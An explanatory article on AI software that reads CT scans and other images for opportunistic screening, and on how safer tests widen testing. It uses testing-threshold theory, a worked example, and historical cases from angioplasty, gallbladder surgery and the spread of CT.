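# How AI tests that replace riskier diagnostics change who gets tested and overseen

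## What AI tests replace, and how opportunistic screening works

An AI test is software that produces a medical finding or a risk estimate from an image, a tracing or a sample. The image is often a CT scan (computed tomography, which combines X-rays from many angles into cross-sections of the body), and in many cases a doctor has already ordered it for another reason. *Merlin* (Blankemeier, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of CT scans in the United States at more than 85 million a year. Software can now use such scans to answer some questions that used to require a needle biopsy, a catheter, an injection of dye or a separate appointment.

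A new, safer test may replace a riskier one for some people (substitution) and be given to others who would otherwise have had no test (expansion). Substitution spares people the riskier procedure, but expansion can lead to more invasive procedures because a positive result usually needs confirming. The total number of invasive procedures may therefore rise or fall. Some expansion is to be expected, since the testing threshold (the probability of disease above which testing does more good than harm) falls as a test gets safer.

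More testing also tends to put more patients under continuing medical monitoring, which is one kind of oversight. Another is the supervision of the tests themselves by regulators, payers and doctors. A health system can have a lot of either kind with little of the other.

### Terms

Doctors order diagnostic tests because of a symptom or suspicion, such as a chest CT for a woman who is coughing up blood. The World Health Organization (WHO) describes the purpose of screening as identifying people in an apparently healthy population who are at higher risk of a condition, as when a health service invites everyone over 50 to take a bowel cancer test.

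CanCon, a European guide to cancer control, uses "opportunistic" for tests that members of the public or their health advisers initiate, such as when a family doctor checks the blood pressure of someone who came in about a sore ankle. Radiologists adopted the term for a more systematic practice. *Methodology for a fully automated pipeline of AI-based body composition tools* describes opportunistic screening as the systematic use of images for purposes unrelated to the reason for the scan. For example, software can measure bone density in every patient who has an abdominal CT, so chance affects only who has a scan.

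An incidental finding is an abnormality unrelated to the reason for the test, such as a lung nodule on a scan for kidney stones. Radiologists have always come across these, but in opportunistic screening someone looks for them deliberately.

A false positive is a positive result in a person without the disease. For example, software marks a fold of the bowel as a tumour, and a colonoscopy shows healthy tissue. Every screening test produces some false positives, as WHO noted in *When is screening for cancer the right course of action* (2022).

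Overdiagnosis is the detection of real disease that would never have harmed the person, such as a slow-growing prostate tumour in a man who dies of a stroke at 85. Further tests will usually expose a false positive, but they will confirm an overdiagnosed cancer because the disease is real. According to *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening*, a 2025 review, nobody can tell such a cancer from a dangerous one at detection, so doctors manage both alike. Surveillance, meaning repeated checks in place of immediate treatment, reduces the harm but does not remove it. The review lists anxiety and the physical risks of repeated testing among the remaining harms, and surveillance often ends in active treatment anyway.

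A follow-up cascade is the chain of further tests, visits and treatments that one result sets off. For example, a lung nodule may lead to a second CT, then a biopsy, and then a collapsed lung caused by the biopsy. In *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*, Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019) surveyed physicians across the United States about these cascades.

*A Just Standard*, a paper on the ethics of brain-imaging research, describes an experiment with UK Biobank, a large British research cohort whose volunteers undergo scans. Researchers compared two ways of checking the scans of 1,000 healthy participants for problems. When radiologists reviewed every scan, 179 people had an incidental finding, and clinical follow-up led to a serious diagnosis in 21 of them. When radiographers, the staff who operate the scanners, passed on only the scans that worried them,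 radiologists confirmed a potentially serious finding in 18 people, 5 of whom turned out to have something serious. The radiographers' method missed 16 of the 21 serious cases but produced only 13 false positives, compared with 158 from the full review. Nearly everyone with a finding had a clinical assessment, and many reported harm to their emotional well-being, finances or work, mostly people whose final diagnosis was not serious. Software that checks every scan resembles the radiologists' full review, except that radiologists' time no longer limits how many scans it can cover.

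### Three kinds of replacement

Software can replace an invasive or riskier procedure. A pathologist grades a kidney tumour by judging how aggressive its cells look, which requires tissue taken with a needle or in an operation. *Cross-Modal Contrastive Learning from Histopathology and CT for Automated Renal Cell Carcinoma* (2026) describes RCC-Align, a model that estimates the grade from a CT scan. Its developers trained it on CT scans paired with microscope slides from the same patients. They pushed the model's internal representations of each pair towards each other, so that features of the tissue shaped what the model extracted from the scan. Once trained, the model needs only the CT scan.

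RCC-Align reached an AUC of 0.719 at separating low-grade from high-grade tumours. AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given one low-grade and one high-grade tumour, RCC-Align ranked the wrong one as more aggressive about 28 times in 100, which seems too often for a surgeon to go without a tissue sample. The developers tested it by dividing two existing research collections into five parts and holding out each part in turn. It would probably do worse on scans from an unfamiliar hospital.

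Software can also read an existing scan in place of a dedicated test. Coronary calcium, the hardened deposits in the heart's arteries that doctors use to estimate heart-attack risk, is normally measured with a CT scan timed to the patient's heartbeat. An ordinary chest CT shows the same deposits, but *Current State of Community-Driven Radiological AI Deployment in Medical Imaging* notes that the beating heart blurs the picture and that hospitals use different scan settings. *Predictive value of coronary artery calcification for osteoporosis in COPD patients*, a July 2026 study of people with chronic lung disease, used software to score the calcium on such scans and lists as an advantage that this adds no cost or radiation. That is true of reading the scan, but not of any follow-up that a high score leads to.

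Bone density is the other standard example. The dedicated test is DXA, a low-dose X-ray scan. On a CT, software measures how strongly the spongy bone inside a vertebra absorbs X-rays, in Hounsfield units. *Opportunistic computed tomography assessment of bone, muscle, and adipose tissue* (Liu and Ge, 2026) reviews how reliable this measurement is. One team ran software on 538,946 CT examinations from 283,499 patients, and in a sample of them it placed the measuring region correctly more than 99% of the time. The result is harder to interpret, because it also varies with the scanner model, the voltage of the X-ray tube and injected dye. Dye raised it by about 11 units in one study and by 33 in another that used a different vertebra.

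Liu and Ge therefore treat a low CT reading as a sign of risk that can identify people who may merit a DXA scan, not as a diagnosis of osteoporosis. If hospitals follow them, the software will send more people to DXA and replace relatively few scans. It is still unclear whether CT should supplement or replace DXA, according to *Opportunistic diagnosis of osteoporosis, fragile bone strength and vertebral fractures*, a review of approved systems. The review also notes that many people who have routine CT scans have cancer or another illness, so treating their bones may not benefit them as it does the general population.

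Finally, software can read an image in place of a specialist. Diabetes damages the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, so clinics photograph the retinas of people with diabetes to catch the damage before they lose sight. When software grades the photograph, patients still sit in front of the same camera and are spared no risky procedure, but they no longer wait for an eye specialist or a trained grader. This changes who gets tested by widening access, since a family practice with a camera can test people who would never have reached an eye clinic.

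### One scan, step by step

Suppose a 60-year-old man has coughed for six weeks, and his doctor orders a chest CT to check for pneumonia or a lung tumour. Ordinary diagnosis would end once a radiologist had read the images and reported whether he has either.

His hospital, however, also runs software on every chest CT to look for other diseases. A chest scan usually includes the upper abdomen and part of the kidneys, so the software computes a score for kidney cancer, though nobody involved in this man's care asked for one. The manufacturer or the hospital had already decided which diseases the software would look for and how high a score would raise a flag. That decision has more effect than any later one on how many patients receive results they didn't ask for.

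The man's score is high enough for a flag. A radiologist looks at the marked spot and decides whether to believe it, which is the first time a person weighs the finding for this patient. If the radiologist dismisses it, the man may never hear of it. Otherwise the radiologist mentions the kidney in the report on a scan ordered for a cough, and the doctor who ordered the scan has to notice the mention, judge whether it matters and decide on a referral. A urologist then proposes a confirmatory test, perhaps a CT with injected dye and after that a biopsy. Each test carries its own risk and needs the agreement of the man, who until then has had no say in the search. He ends up with an all-clear, with treatment, or under surveillance.

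The University of Cambridge describes a woman who went through the later steps after joining the Yorkshire Kidney Screening Trial, which offered an abdominal CT to people who came for a lung cancer scan. She had never been ill. The scan showed a cancer, which doctors destroyed with ultrasound, without cutting, in May 2023. She then had a scan and a blood test every month until she got the all-clear that October. She is glad she took part. Unlike the man with the cough, she had agreed to the abdominal scan. Neither she nor her doctors can find out whether the tumour would have gone on to harm her.

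### What software could read by late 2026

RADAR, a Cambridge model from December 2026, looks for kidney cancer on CT scans taken without injected dye. Radiologists normally rely on the dye to diagnose kidney tumours, so software that works without it would make many plain scans possible kidney tests. RADAR's test scans came from the Yorkshire trial. Stewart, Godoy and Farquhar (2025), in *Abdominal non-contrast Computed Tomography scanning to screen for kidney cancer*, report that uptake in the trial was high and that serious findings were about as common as in established programmes such as bowel cancer screening. They also note that the trial was limited to a fixed age range and to people who had already come for lung cancer screening. Both limits apply to RADAR's results on those scans. A hospital in Tartu, Estonia, plans to run a different kidney cancer model on all its abdominal CTs,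 ecancer reports in *AI helps detect kidney cancer faster*.

The COCA model looks for bowel cancer on plain CT, which radiologists had long considered unsuitable because the tumour looks so much like the tissue around it. In *Colorectal cancer detection using non-contrast CT and deep learning* (2026), Chen, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues trained it on 1,321 patients with the disease and 1,357 people without it, then tested it on 2,053 patients at six centres, where the AUC ranged from 0.967 to 0.996. Ten radiologists also read plain scans with and without its help. COCA's sensitivity (the share of cancers it caught) was 20.4% higher than the radiologists', and its specificity (the share of cancer-free people it correctly cleared) was 5.4% higher.

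A harder test of COCA used consecutive patients from emergency departments, wards, clinics and check-ups. Its sensitivity was 88.2% and its specificity 99.5% among 9,016 of them, and 86.6% and 99.8% among another 18,427. In the second group, the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are true, was 63.4%. The second group's figures imply that roughly 4 in 1,000 of those patients had bowel cancer. In a population where 1 in 1,000 had it, the same software would have a positive predictive value of about 30%, so most of the people it flagged would not have cancer.

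At the lower specificity, COCA would produce about 50 false positives for every 10,000 people, according to AJMC's *AI Model Flags Colorectal Cancer on Routine Noncontrast CT Scans* (2026). The developers propose that experts review each flag before anyone recalls a patient. Many of the people wrongly flagged had another bowel condition, such as Crohn's disease or diverticulitis. Some would benefit from knowing, and all would need follow-up. COCA found five cancers that clinicians had missed, but it missed about one cancer in eight and does not assess benign growths, so a clear result cannot replace a colonoscopy.

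Percival, from the University of Pennsylvania, is broader. Its developers trained it on roughly 400,000 CT scans from about 50,000 patients, and they link scan findings to laboratory values and later illness. According to Penn Medicine's *AI model can uncover unseen health issues in CT scans* (2026), it flagged pancreatic cancer, cirrhosis and bacterial pneumonia much more reliably than a similar model, TotalSegmentator, and it detected traces of chronic kidney disease and of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The atrial fibrillation result is difficult to check by the path described above. A radiologist can look at a spot that COCA has marked and disagree, but an irregular heartbeat leaves no spot on a still image, so the radiologist has little to check and confirmation depends on another test. Percival is still in preclinical testing, and the team hopes to try it out early in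 2027. Merlin, the general CT model that Blankemeier and colleagues built, makes similar forecasts. Shown two patients, it picks the one at higher risk of future disease about 75% of the time, according to NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments*.

Good accuracy on a test set does not show that patients benefit. Chen and colleagues ran COCA on scans from patients whose care had already taken place, so their results cannot show whether anyone would have lived longer or merely learned of the cancer sooner, or how many people would have had a needless colonoscopy. To find that out, researchers have to compare patients whose doctors receive the software's findings with patients whose doctors do not. Liu and Ge ask separately whether a measurement is accurate, whether it predicts illness, whether it changes what doctors do, and whether that change helps. For automated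 readings of bone, muscle and fat, they find strong evidence on accuracy but little on whether the change in care helps.

### Pickhardt's case

The radiologist Perry Pickhardt is the best-known advocate of opportunistic screening. He has been interested in it for more than two decades, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Perry Pickhardt talks opportunistic CT screening on RSNA podcast*. In his lecture *Value-added Opportunistic Screening*, Pickhardt (2023) points out that body CTs, which a very large number of adults have, already contain objective measurements of fat, muscle, bone, liver and calcium that software can now extract automatically. The patient has already had the radiation, so leaving the measurements unread looks like waste. His other names for the practice include "value-added" and "serendipitous" screening.

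This argument is strong for the scan itself but weaker for the practice as a whole, because the visits, confirmatory tests and surveillance that follow a flag cost as much as they always did. Pickhardt and his co-authors accept that benefit and cost-effectiveness still need demonstrating, and they count payment among the obstacles. In a passage that Radiology Business quotes in *Breaking down the barriers to ‘opportunistic,’ population health-focused CT screening*, they suggest that success could eventually justify CT scans done purely for screening. Those would be additional scans, so their radiation and price would count against them, as with any other test. COCA's developers are also moving towards dedicated screening, and one of their two planned studies is a screening programme for adults aged 45 to 75 who have no symptoms.

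## Why a safer test widens testing: the theory

A diagnostic test can hurt a person directly, as when a biopsy needle punctures a lung, or indirectly, when a wrong result leads doctors to treat someone who is healthy. Whether those risks are worth taking depends on how likely the person is to have the disease, because someone who almost certainly doesn't have it has almost nothing to gain from the test. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gives a formula for the testing threshold, the probability of disease above which testing is worth its risks. The formula can be used to calculate how far the threshold falls when a test gets safer.

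### The testing threshold

Pauker and Kassirer had begun in 1975 with a simpler question, which *The threshold model revisited* restates: at what probability of disease is a doctor indifferent between treating and not treating? Let p be the probability that the patient is sick, B the benefit of treating a sick person and R the harm of treating a healthy one. The expected benefit of treatment is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × R, so the two are equal when p = R / (B + R). If B is ten times R, this threshold is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

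A test adds another option. If the probability of disease is below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above a higher cutoff, which Pauker and Kassirer called the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing, because a negative result would rarely justify withholding treatment. Between the two thresholds, the doctor should test and act on the result.

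To find the testing threshold, take a patient whom the doctor would otherwise leave untreated. Let sens be the test's sensitivity and fpr its false-positive rate, the share of healthy people who test positive anyway. T is the risk of the test itself, which everyone who has it bears. The test is worth doing when

p × sens × B > (1 − p) × fpr × R + T

The left side is the chance that the patient is sick and the test catches it, multiplied by the benefit of treatment. The right side is the chance that the patient is healthy and tests positive, multiplied by the harm of acting on that result, plus the risk of the test. Moving every term that contains p to the left gives p × (sens × B + fpr × R) > fpr × R + T, so

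testing threshold = (fpr × R + T) / (sens × B + fpr × R)

T appears only in the numerator, so a safer test lowers the threshold. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, derive the same formula but include the test's financial cost in T as well as its harm, so a cheaper test widens testing just as a safer one does. They also trace the core of the calculation to Charles Sanders Peirce, who used it in 1884 to put a value on tornado forecasts.

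A 2013 European Society of Cardiology guideline set a threshold of this kind, advising doctors not to test for stable coronary artery disease (narrowed heart arteries) when its probability was below 15%. Böttcher and Felder point out that the society left out the cost and harm of the tests, and implicitly assumed that treating a healthy person does as much harm as treating a sick one does good. The society put both sensitivity and specificity at about 85%. With those numbers, T at zero and B equal to R, the formula gives 0.15 / (0.85 + 0.15), or the society's 15%. If treatment helped the sick ten times as much as it hurt the healthy, the threshold would be under 2%. Two doctors who agree about a test's accuracy can therefore disagree widely about whom to test if they weigh the benefit and harm of treatment differently.

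### A worked example

For a hypothetical disease, treatment lowers a sick person's risk of death by 10 percentage points (B) but gives a healthy person a 1% risk of death (R). The existing test catches 90% of cases, gives a false positive in 10% of healthy people, and kills 2 in 1,000 people tested (T = 0.2%). The testing threshold is therefore (0.1 × 1% + 0.2%) / (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 1%) = 0.3% / 9.1%, or about 3.3%.

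Suppose software is equally accurate from a scan, at a risk of 0.002%. The numerator drops to 0.102% and the threshold to about 1.1%, a third of what it was, although the test is a hundred times safer. Even a test with no risk would leave the threshold at about 1.1%, because false positives still do harm. Only better accuracy can push it much lower. If the false-positive rate were 0.5%, about what the bowel cancer model COCA had in the weaker of its two large groups, the threshold would be 0.08%.

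The upper limit also rises, from about 37% to about 47%. Some patients whom doctors would once have treated on suspicion are now worth testing first, and a negative result may spare them the treatment. But few people have risks that high, so nearly all of the growth in testing comes from the low end of the risk range.

How much testing grows depends on how risk varies across the population. Suppose the risks of 100,000 people follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1%, so most people have a low risk and a few have a high one. The share of people whose risk exceeds x is e^(−x/1%). About 3,700 people have a risk above 3.3% and about 32,600 have a risk above 1.1%, so the number worth testing grows almost ninefold.

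The software's positives need confirming. Suppose doctors do this with the old, risky test. Of the 32,600 people, about 690 have the disease. The software flags 620 of them, along with some 3,190 healthy people, so about 3,800 people have the old test, about as many as before. The old test now confirms about 560 cases, roughly four times the 143 it found when doctors used it alone.

Doctors who took confirmation with the old test into account would set their threshold below 1.1%. Confirmation makes a false positive less harmful. A healthy person whom the software flags now faces the 0.2% risk of the old test and a one-in-ten chance of needless treatment, for a total risk of 0.3%, down from 1%. A sick person gains slightly less than before, because the old test has its own risk and misses some cases. Putting these values into the formula gives a threshold of about 0.4%, and two-thirds of the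 population is above that.

| Who is tested | People tested | Risky procedures | Cases confirmed | Net deaths avoided if every case is dangerous | Net deaths avoided if half are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old test alone, risk above 3.3% | 3,700 | 3,700 | 143 | 3 | −5 |
| Software first, risk above 1.1% | 32,600 | 3,800 | 560 | 45 | 14 |
| Software first, risk above 0.4% | 66,900 | 7,400 | 760 | 53 | 11 |
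| Software reads everyone | 100,000 | 10,800 | 810 | 48 | 3 |

Net deaths avoided are the deaths that treatment prevents minus the deaths that the tests and needless treatment cause. If every case is dangerous, the software is a large improvement, and lowering the threshold to 0.4% is worth it even though the number of risky procedures doubles.

The last column shows what happens if half of the cases would never have harmed the person. Treating those cases does no good and carries the same 1% risk as treating a healthy person, so the average benefit of treating a confirmed case falls from 10% to 4.5%. Most of the gain disappears, and the threshold of 0.4% now does worse than 1.1%. Both columns have the same number of confirmed cases, so a hospital that tracks only how many cancers it finds can't tell which situation it is in.

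The bottom row shows opportunistic screening. In the Pauker–Kassirer model, a doctor estimates the patient's risk, compares it with the threshold and often decides to do nothing. Software that runs on every scan skips these steps, so it also reads the scans of people whose risk is too low for a test to be worthwhile. Testing everyone, instead of only patients above the 0.4% threshold, adds about 3,400 risky procedures and confirms 50 more cases. If all 50 are dangerous, treating them prevents about five deaths, but the added procedures alone cause nearly seven deaths. A hospital can compensate by raising the score at which the software flags a patient, which lowers the false-positive rate but misses more disease.

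Böttcher and Felder work through a similar sequence with real tests. Colonoscopy perforates the bowel in about 0.04% of people, and 7.5% of those perforations are fatal. In their example, people with a 2% chance of bowel cancer have a stool test for blood, then a stool DNA test if the first is positive, and a colonoscopy only if both are. About 17 in 1,000 would reach colonoscopy, and Böttcher and Felder call its side effects negligible in this case. Their calculation assumes, as the table does, that the tests' errors are independent, though they acknowledge that results may be correlated in practice. A harmless lump that the software flags as a tumour may also look like one on the confirming scan. More healthy people would then test positive twice and go on to treatment.

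### When risky procedures fall

Whether the number of risky procedures rises or falls depends on how much testing grows and how many tests come back positive. Let G be the number of people who have the new test divided by the number who used to have the old one, and let s be the share of new tests that come back positive. If every positive leads to the risky procedure and nobody else has it, the number of procedures changes by a factor of G × s, so it falls only if G is smaller than 1 / s. In the example with the 1.1% threshold, 11.7% of people test positive, so the break-even growth in testing is about 8.5-fold. Testing grows 8.8-fold, so procedures rise slightly.

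A test will produce false positives at its usual rate no matter how low the risk of the people tested. If that rate is 10%, procedures are bound to rise once testing has grown tenfold. If software flags only one scan in 100, testing can grow a hundredfold before that happens.

The rule also assumes that a negative result spares the person the old procedure. With COCA it doesn't, so most colonoscopies that follow its flags would add to the existing ones. When doctors wouldn't have ordered the procedure for anyone in the group, the test can't prevent any procedures, and any positive result raises the total.

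A test's average positive predictive value overstates how well it performs among the people added by a lower threshold. In the example, the software's positive predictive value is 16% across all 32,600 people, but it is 23% for someone at the old threshold of 3.3% and 9% for someone at the new threshold of 1.1%. At the new threshold, ten out of eleven positives are therefore false. As the people tested become healthier, every 1,000 tests produce fewer true positives but nearly the same number of false ones.

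A similar pattern appears in emergency departments. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2016) analysed 1.9 million emergency visits by American Medicare patients between 2000 and 2009 to see which doctors ordered a chest CT for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The tenth of doctors who scanned least scanned 1.7% of their patients, and the tenth who scanned most scanned 8.2%. Scans ordered by the doctors who scanned most found clots less often. If these doctors had scanned more only because their patients were sicker, their scans should have found clots at least as often, so the lower rate suggests that they had a lower threshold for scanning and tested more low-risk patients.

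### Substitution and expansion in surgery

Economists studied the same problem in medical treatment before AI tests existed. In *Technological development and medical productivity*, Cutler and Huckman (2003) asked why medical innovations that cost less per patient often raise total spending. They studied angioplasty, in which a doctor threads a balloon through a small incision to open a blocked heart artery. It is cheaper and less traumatic than bypass surgery, which had been the main procedure for severe blockages, while people with milder disease took medicines. They called it substitution when patients had angioplasty instead of a bypass, and expansion when they had it instead of medicines alone.

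In New York State, bypass operations and angioplasties rose together for most of the period from 1982 to 2000. Bypass operations fell only after 1997, while angioplasties kept growing. Early angioplasty had high rates of re-blockage and death, so doctors mostly reserved it for mild disease. The stent, a small coil that props the artery open, made angioplasty an alternative to bypass for sicker patients. The share of New York's angioplasty patients who received a stent rose from 1% in 1993 to 71% in 1997.

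Cutler and Huckman compared how angioplasty and bypass rates moved together across the state's 62 counties. They estimated that 25 to 32 of every 100 additional angioplasties in 1998–2000 replaced a bypass that doctors would have performed in 1989–1991. The others were expansion, going to patients who would not have had a bypass. Each expansion patient added about $7,900 to costs over five years and each substitution saved about $2,700, so the savings offset only 11% to 16% of the added cost. The estimate holds only if unmeasured differences between counties had the same effect throughout the period, but separate clinical records support it. Among patients with moderately severe disease, angioplasty made up 62% of the two procedures in 1993 but 79% of the procedures added by 1995.

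Cutler and Huckman's evidence suggests that the expansion of angioplasty improved health by enough to justify the cost, though they had to make several assumptions about the early years. This conclusion doesn't carry over easily to tests. The people who gained access to angioplasty had diseased arteries, whereas most of the people a safer test brings in don't have the disease, so they can't benefit from its detection. Cutler and Huckman also cite a 1989 study of pairs of diagnostic tests by Eisenberg and colleagues, which found that new tests tended to add to older ones more than replace them.

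Gallbladder removal shows how an increase in operations can offset a gain in safety. From 1989, American surgeons quickly adopted keyhole surgery, done through small cuts, for gallstones. Steiner, Bass and Talamini, in *Surgical rates and operative mortality for open and laparoscopic cholecystectomy in Maryland* (1994), used discharge records from all 54 of Maryland's acute care hospitals. Deaths per operation fell by a third, from 0.84% in 1989 to 0.56% in 1992, but the rate of operations rose by 28% and the total number of deaths did not change significantly. By the break-even rule, a one-third fall in risk per operation reduces total deaths as long as operations grow by less than half. Growth of 28% should have left about 15% fewer deaths, a difference small enough to be hidden by chance variation in a single state.

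The growth came more from the new technique than from a general rise in surgery. *Increased cholecystectomy rate after the introduction of laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Legorreta, Silber and colleagues, 1993) found that gallbladder removals rose among members of a health plan while appendix and hernia operations did not. RAND's *Indications for and Outcomes of Cholecystectomy* found that nearly all of the increase between 1989 and 1993 was in patients with uncomplicated gallstones and in planned admissions, and takes this as support for the idea that surgeons had lowered their threshold for operating. In 1993 there were also fewer infections and heart and lung complications, but serious injuries during the operation, such as cuts to the bile duct, were more common. Some of the extra operations probably prevented emergencies, since severe gallstone disease became about 10% less common in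 Canada after keyhole surgery arrived.

### How doctors depart from the model

Hardly any doctor computes a threshold, and many have a poor idea of the probability they would need to use one. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues surveyed 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in American primary care for *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021). For a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or risk factors, their median estimate of the chance of breast cancer was 5%, compared with 0.2% to 0.3% based on the evidence. After a positive mammogram, their median estimate was 50%, compared with 3% to 9%.

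Another question described a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with 100% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate. The median answer for the chance that someone who tested positive had the disease was 95%, but the correct answer is 2%. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 doctors in Istanbul also gave a median answer of 95% to a similar question.

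Errors of that size matter more than refinements to the formula. In the worked example, a doctor who believed that a patient with a 0.3% risk had a 5% risk would order even the old, dangerous test. A doctor who also overestimates what a positive result means will then order more follow-up.

Abaluck and colleagues estimated doctors' implicit risk thresholds from the patients each doctor only just decided to scan. If 4% of those patients have a clot, the doctor's threshold is about 4%. The average threshold was 5.6%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points, so some doctors scanned almost anyone with the right symptoms and others scanned only people at high risk. Under the researchers' assumptions about costs and benefits, 84% of doctors were scanning patients for whom the costs outweighed the benefits.

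They found that choosing the wrong patients caused a larger loss. Doctors gave too little weight to a recent hospital stay, some cancers and a previous clot, and too much to conditions with symptoms like those of a clot, such as chronic lung disease. They scanned Black patients less often than others, although Black patients who had the scan were more likely to have a clot. Ending all overtesting would have raised the net benefit of scanning by 60%, but weighting the known risk factors correctly would have raised it by more than 300%. The model assumes that doctors rank patients by risk and test down the list to the threshold. If the ranking is this poor, a safer test will reach many people far below the threshold while some far above it still go untested.

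Lawsuits and fees also move the threshold. A doctor who fears a lawsuit over a missed diagnosis acts as if the formula's B were larger, and one who earns a fee for each test acts as if T were smaller. Frakes and Gruber studied the US military health system, where active-duty patients treated on base by military doctors cannot sue for malpractice, but their relatives can. They also followed patients who gained the right to sue when a base hospital closed. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that patients who couldn't sue had 22% less diagnostic testing, with no evidence of worse health.

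Abaluck and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent link between a state's malpractice laws and its doctors' thresholds. The military evidence is probably the better guide to whether lawsuits matter, because it compares patients who can sue with patients who can't, while caps on damages only make a suit less costly. But military doctors are more often on salary, and their patients are healthier than most.

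*Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?* (Clemens and Gottlieb, 2014) studies a 1997 change in the regions Medicare uses to adjust its payments, which raised fees in some areas relative to others. A 2% increase in fees led to about 3% more care, and elective procedures such as cataract surgery responded much more strongly than less discretionary ones. Tests for people at low risk are usually discretionary too, so a payment for each AI reading could widen testing beyond what the gain in safety would justify.

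### When the test's accuracy is uncertain

The formula treats a test's error rates as known. This assumption matters more the safer the test is, because false positives make up almost all of the remaining harm. If the true false-positive rate in the worked example were 20% instead of 10%, the old test's threshold would rise from 3.3% to 4.3%, but the software's would double to 2.2%. The number of people worth testing with the software would fall from 32,600 to about 11,100.

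Studies usually measure a test's error rates against a reference test that also makes mistakes. Obradović and Ziegler (2026) show in *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* that this can leave a doctor less certain after the test than before, whichever result comes back. This effect, called dilation, arises when the study's data are compatible both with the test being informative and with it being uninformative.

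One of their examples is a test that agrees with the reference for 80% of the people who are positive on the reference and 97% of those who are negative, enough to meet the World Health Organization's minimum for rapid COVID-19 tests. Suppose that 60% of the people in the study are positive on the reference, and that the reference never gives a false positive but catches only 61% of the sick. Then about 98% of the people in the study are sick, and nearly everyone who is negative on the reference is a case it missed. The new test is also negative for 97% of those people, so it misses nearly all the same cases. Its true sensitivity is only about 49% to 50%, and because the study includes so few healthy people, its true specificity could be anywhere from 27% to 100%. If a doctor put the probability of disease at 50% before the test, it would be between 40% and 100% after a positive result and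 between 33% and 66% after a negative one.

That example needs a poor reference test, though some COVID-19 swab tests may have been about that weak. Obradović and Ziegler's real case doesn't need one. An influential early study recommended chest CT for detecting COVID-19 because it was positive in 96.5% of people with a positive swab, and some Dutch hospitals later used CT for screening. But CT was also positive in about three-quarters of people with a negative swab. Even if the swab caught 90% of infections and never gave a false positive, the data are consistent with the scan carrying no information about who was infected. Software graded against radiologists' opinions could have the same problem, particularly if it learned from those opinions and repeats their mistakes.

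Obradović and Ziegler conclude that a doctor who judges each option by its worst plausible outcome gains nothing from such a test even if it is free, and should avoid it if it has any cost. This conclusion depends on the doctor reasoning from the worst case and considering every possible pair of error rates separately. A doctor who assigned weights to those pairs and averaged over them would get a single probability after each result, with no dilation, but the study provides no basis for choosing the weights.

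## What happened when CT and MRI replaced riskier tests

Before CT, a doctor who suspected a brain tumour could not see the brain on an ordinary X-ray. In pneumoencephalography, the doctor drained fluid from around the brain through a needle in the lower back, replaced it with air, and took X-rays in which the air outlined the brain. Patients often had severe headaches and vomiting afterwards. Doctors could also inject dye into an artery in the neck, but this could cause a stroke. To examine the spine, they injected dye into the canal around the spinal cord. When doctors could not explain an illness in the abdomen, surgeons often opened the patient up to look.

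A London hospital scanned the first CT patient in 1971. MRI, which uses magnetic fields and radio waves instead of X-rays, reached hospitals in the early 1980s. Pneumoencephalography, which involved putting air around the brain, almost disappeared. Few people had ever had that procedure, though, and far more went on to have scans.

Smith-Bindman, Miglioretti and colleagues (2012), in *Use of Diagnostic Imaging Studies and Associated Radiation Exposure*, tracked imaging in six large American health systems, which had between one and two million members a year, from 1996 to 2010. CT examinations rose from 52 to 149 per 1,000 members a year, and MRI from 17 to 65. Nuclear medicine, which makes images from radioactive tracers, fell from 32 to 21. The category that includes catheter angiography (X-rays taken while dye flows from a tube inside an artery) fell by only 1.3% a year. The decline in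 these older tests accounts for a small part of the growth in CT and MRI.

These health systems both insured and treated their members, and their doctors had no direct financial incentive to order scans. Even so, CT use among members aged 65 and over grew by 10.2% a year from 1998 to 2005, compared with 10.1% among Medicare patients whose doctors earned a fee for each service. In 2006 the older members had 15% fewer CTs and 35% fewer MRIs per person than those Medicare patients. The members may have been healthier, but the figures suggest that fees affect the amount of scanning more than how fast it grows.

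Canada had similar growth under public insurance. Smith-Bindman, Kwan and colleagues (2019), in *Trends in Use of Medical Imaging in US Health Care Systems*, compared seven American systems with Ontario from 2000 to 2016. Among people aged 65 and over, CT rose from 204 to 428 examinations per 1,000 people per year in the American systems and from 161 to 409 in Ontario. MRI rose from 62 to 139 in the American systems and from 13 to 89 in Ontario. Growth slowed in both countries after the mid-2000s but didn't stop. Neither study could establish how much patients gained from the additional imaging.

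### Blood clots in the lungs

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot in the lungs, and a large one can kill within hours. Until the late 1990s, doctors usually looked for clots with a ventilation-perfusion scan, which uses a camera to compare where inhaled and injected radioactive tracers reach. If the result was unclear, they could pass a catheter through the heart into the lung arteries and inject dye. CT angiography, which spread from 1998, needs only an injection into a vein and a quick scan.

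Wang, Miglioretti and colleagues (2020), in *Trends in Imaging for Suspected Pulmonary Embolism Across US Health Care Systems*, counted these tests among adults in seven health systems from 2004 to 2016, covering 52 million person-years. CT angiography rose from 1.8 to 9.9 per 1,000 person-years, while the older scan fell from 1.7 to 0.9. Doctors added about ten CT scans for each older scan they stopped doing. The combined rate of the two tests tripled, even though some of the replacement had already happened by 2004.

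The additional people tested were mostly at lower risk. *How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism*, a review, reports that the share of tested patients who had a clot fell from about 25% in the 2000s to around 5% in the most recent trials. The clots found also became milder. *CT Pulmonary Angiography*, an analysis of 4,048 scans in one American emergency department between 2004 and 2009, found that the odds of a positive scan showing a clot with no sign of heart strain or injury rose 39% a year.

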